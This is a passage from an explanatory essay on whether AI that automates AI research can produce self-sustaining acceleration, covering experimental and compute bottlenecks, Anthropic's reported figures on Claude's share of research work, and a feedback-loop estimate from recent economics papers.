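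Laboratory biology involves far more waiting that computers can't remove. If a drug takes ten years to develop, and six of those years are spent observing its effects in animals and patients, even instant thinking would make development only 1.7 times faster. Better predictions could still help a great deal by keeping bad drugs out of trials. If they raised the success rate from one drug in ten to one in two, the same number of trials would yield five times as many new drugs, though each trial would take as long as before. As Anthropic acknowledges, no amount of intelligence can reveal the effects of taking a drug for decades before those decades have passed.

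Some waiting comes from institutions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, notes that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One likely reason was a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. People could change that rule much more easily than the speed at which a cell grows, but they might want to keep some such delays. In the paper's thought experiment, the past century's events happen ten times faster, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

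Despite these limits, the Forethought paper predicts that AI will bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Its argument is that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. By the formula, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if the waiting that remains, after researchers have cut every experiment they can, would take no more than ten years of the century. That seems plausible for mathematics and computer science, but much less so for drug development or particle physics, where the paper also predicts slower gains.

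### Experiments on AI

AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and biology. Its experiments run on computers, but many require training a model, which takes time and a large number of expensive chips. A thousand automated researchers might quickly come up with a thousand good ideas and then have to wait for chips to test them.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on such bottlenecks. It cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development computing power for the final training of its models, and most of the rest for experiments. Researchers disagree about whether smarter AI could manage with fewer or smaller experiments. One study compared how AI companies divided their spending between staff and computing as prices changed, to see how easily one could replace the other, but its results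 were inconclusive.

Small experiments may also mislead. Another study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss found that many improvements in training methods help large models much more than small ones. They illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose a model's ability is 100 when the quality of its training methods and the computing power used for training are both 10, and that raising the quality of the methods to 1,000 changes nothing because computing power is still 10. If real training worked like this, automated researchers could invent much better methods and see no benefit until someone built more data centres. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to have more computing power every year. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for and found different methods.

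In a small experiment, Anthropic gave a group of AI agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week on it and closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing power. But their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

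Some economists think AI could overcome such bottlenecks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth became explosive within six years, partly because higher output paid for more research. They found that bottlenecks do not prevent this as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough. That condition is in dispute, since Kelly argues that some tasks cannot go faster whoever does them.

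### How fast AI research is going

The most detailed figures on how AI affects AI research come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how capable its models appear. In September 2026 the company said, based on its internal records, that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. This means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

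| Anthropic's own figures | Earlier | Latest | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | Measures who does the work, not how fast it goes |
| Researchers' output compared with working without AI | No comparable figure | 4 times (March 2026) | The median guess in a poll of 130 staff |
| Claude's next step judged better than the researcher's | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) | Covers only moments when the researcher had gone off course, with another Claude as judge |

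If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time and the rest went no faster than before, Anthropic's research would go only 1.35 times faster. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or lower, because people still have to supervise the tasks it leads. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it said that the model was not close to replacing its research staff and did not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

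The last row of the table matters because choosing the next step well reduces the number of experiments a project needs. But Anthropic also tested moments when the researcher had made a good choice, and in those cases the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude may help a researcher get back on course and still be unable to plan the whole project.

Outsiders can check very little of this. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that benchmark scores, the main public data, may not reflect how much of the real work AI is doing.

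### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI is improving AI fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or more computing power. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Their calculation has three steps:

1. A model that scores one point higher makes research more productive by some percentage, x.
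2. A 1% increase in research effort eventually makes training methods about 1% more efficient. The paper assumes this because both have roughly tripled each year.
3. Training methods that are 1% more efficient add about 0.065 points to the score.

One extra point therefore leads to 0.065x further points. The feedback sustains itself if this number is more than one, which requires x to be at least 15%.

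The estimate of x uses the fourfold increase in output that Anthropic's researchers reported. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when its effect on productivity was not clearly above zero. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, one extra point leads to slightly less than 0.6 of another, which leads to about a third of another, and so on, for a total of just under two and a half points. The feedback dies out because each gain is smaller than the last, as in a reactor where each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron.

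This result depends heavily on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that training methods become ten times as efficient each year, instead of three. If everything else stays the same, that lowers the threshold to about 7%, so a return of 9% would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. But they think the fourfold increase is very likely an overestimate, and they cite a survey in which technical workers put their own gains at between 1.4 and 2 times. A doubling would give a return of only about 4% per point, which is below both thresholds. However, the return has been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate what the newest models contribute.

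Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calculation "very loose" in an informal note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They write that the evidence for each proposed bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. However efficient that process becomes, the total computing power needed can never fall by more than half. This is Amdahl's law again, with computing power in place of time. Progress would speed up while AI improved the first process, then slow down until it could improve the other.

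The acceleration might also be confined to abilities that are easy to test. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could get much better at coding, mathematics and improving its own training methods while progress stays slow in fields where abilities are harder to test. But they add that such a system might discover how to learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while in use. That would help most in fields such as biology, where each new example can take months to obtain.
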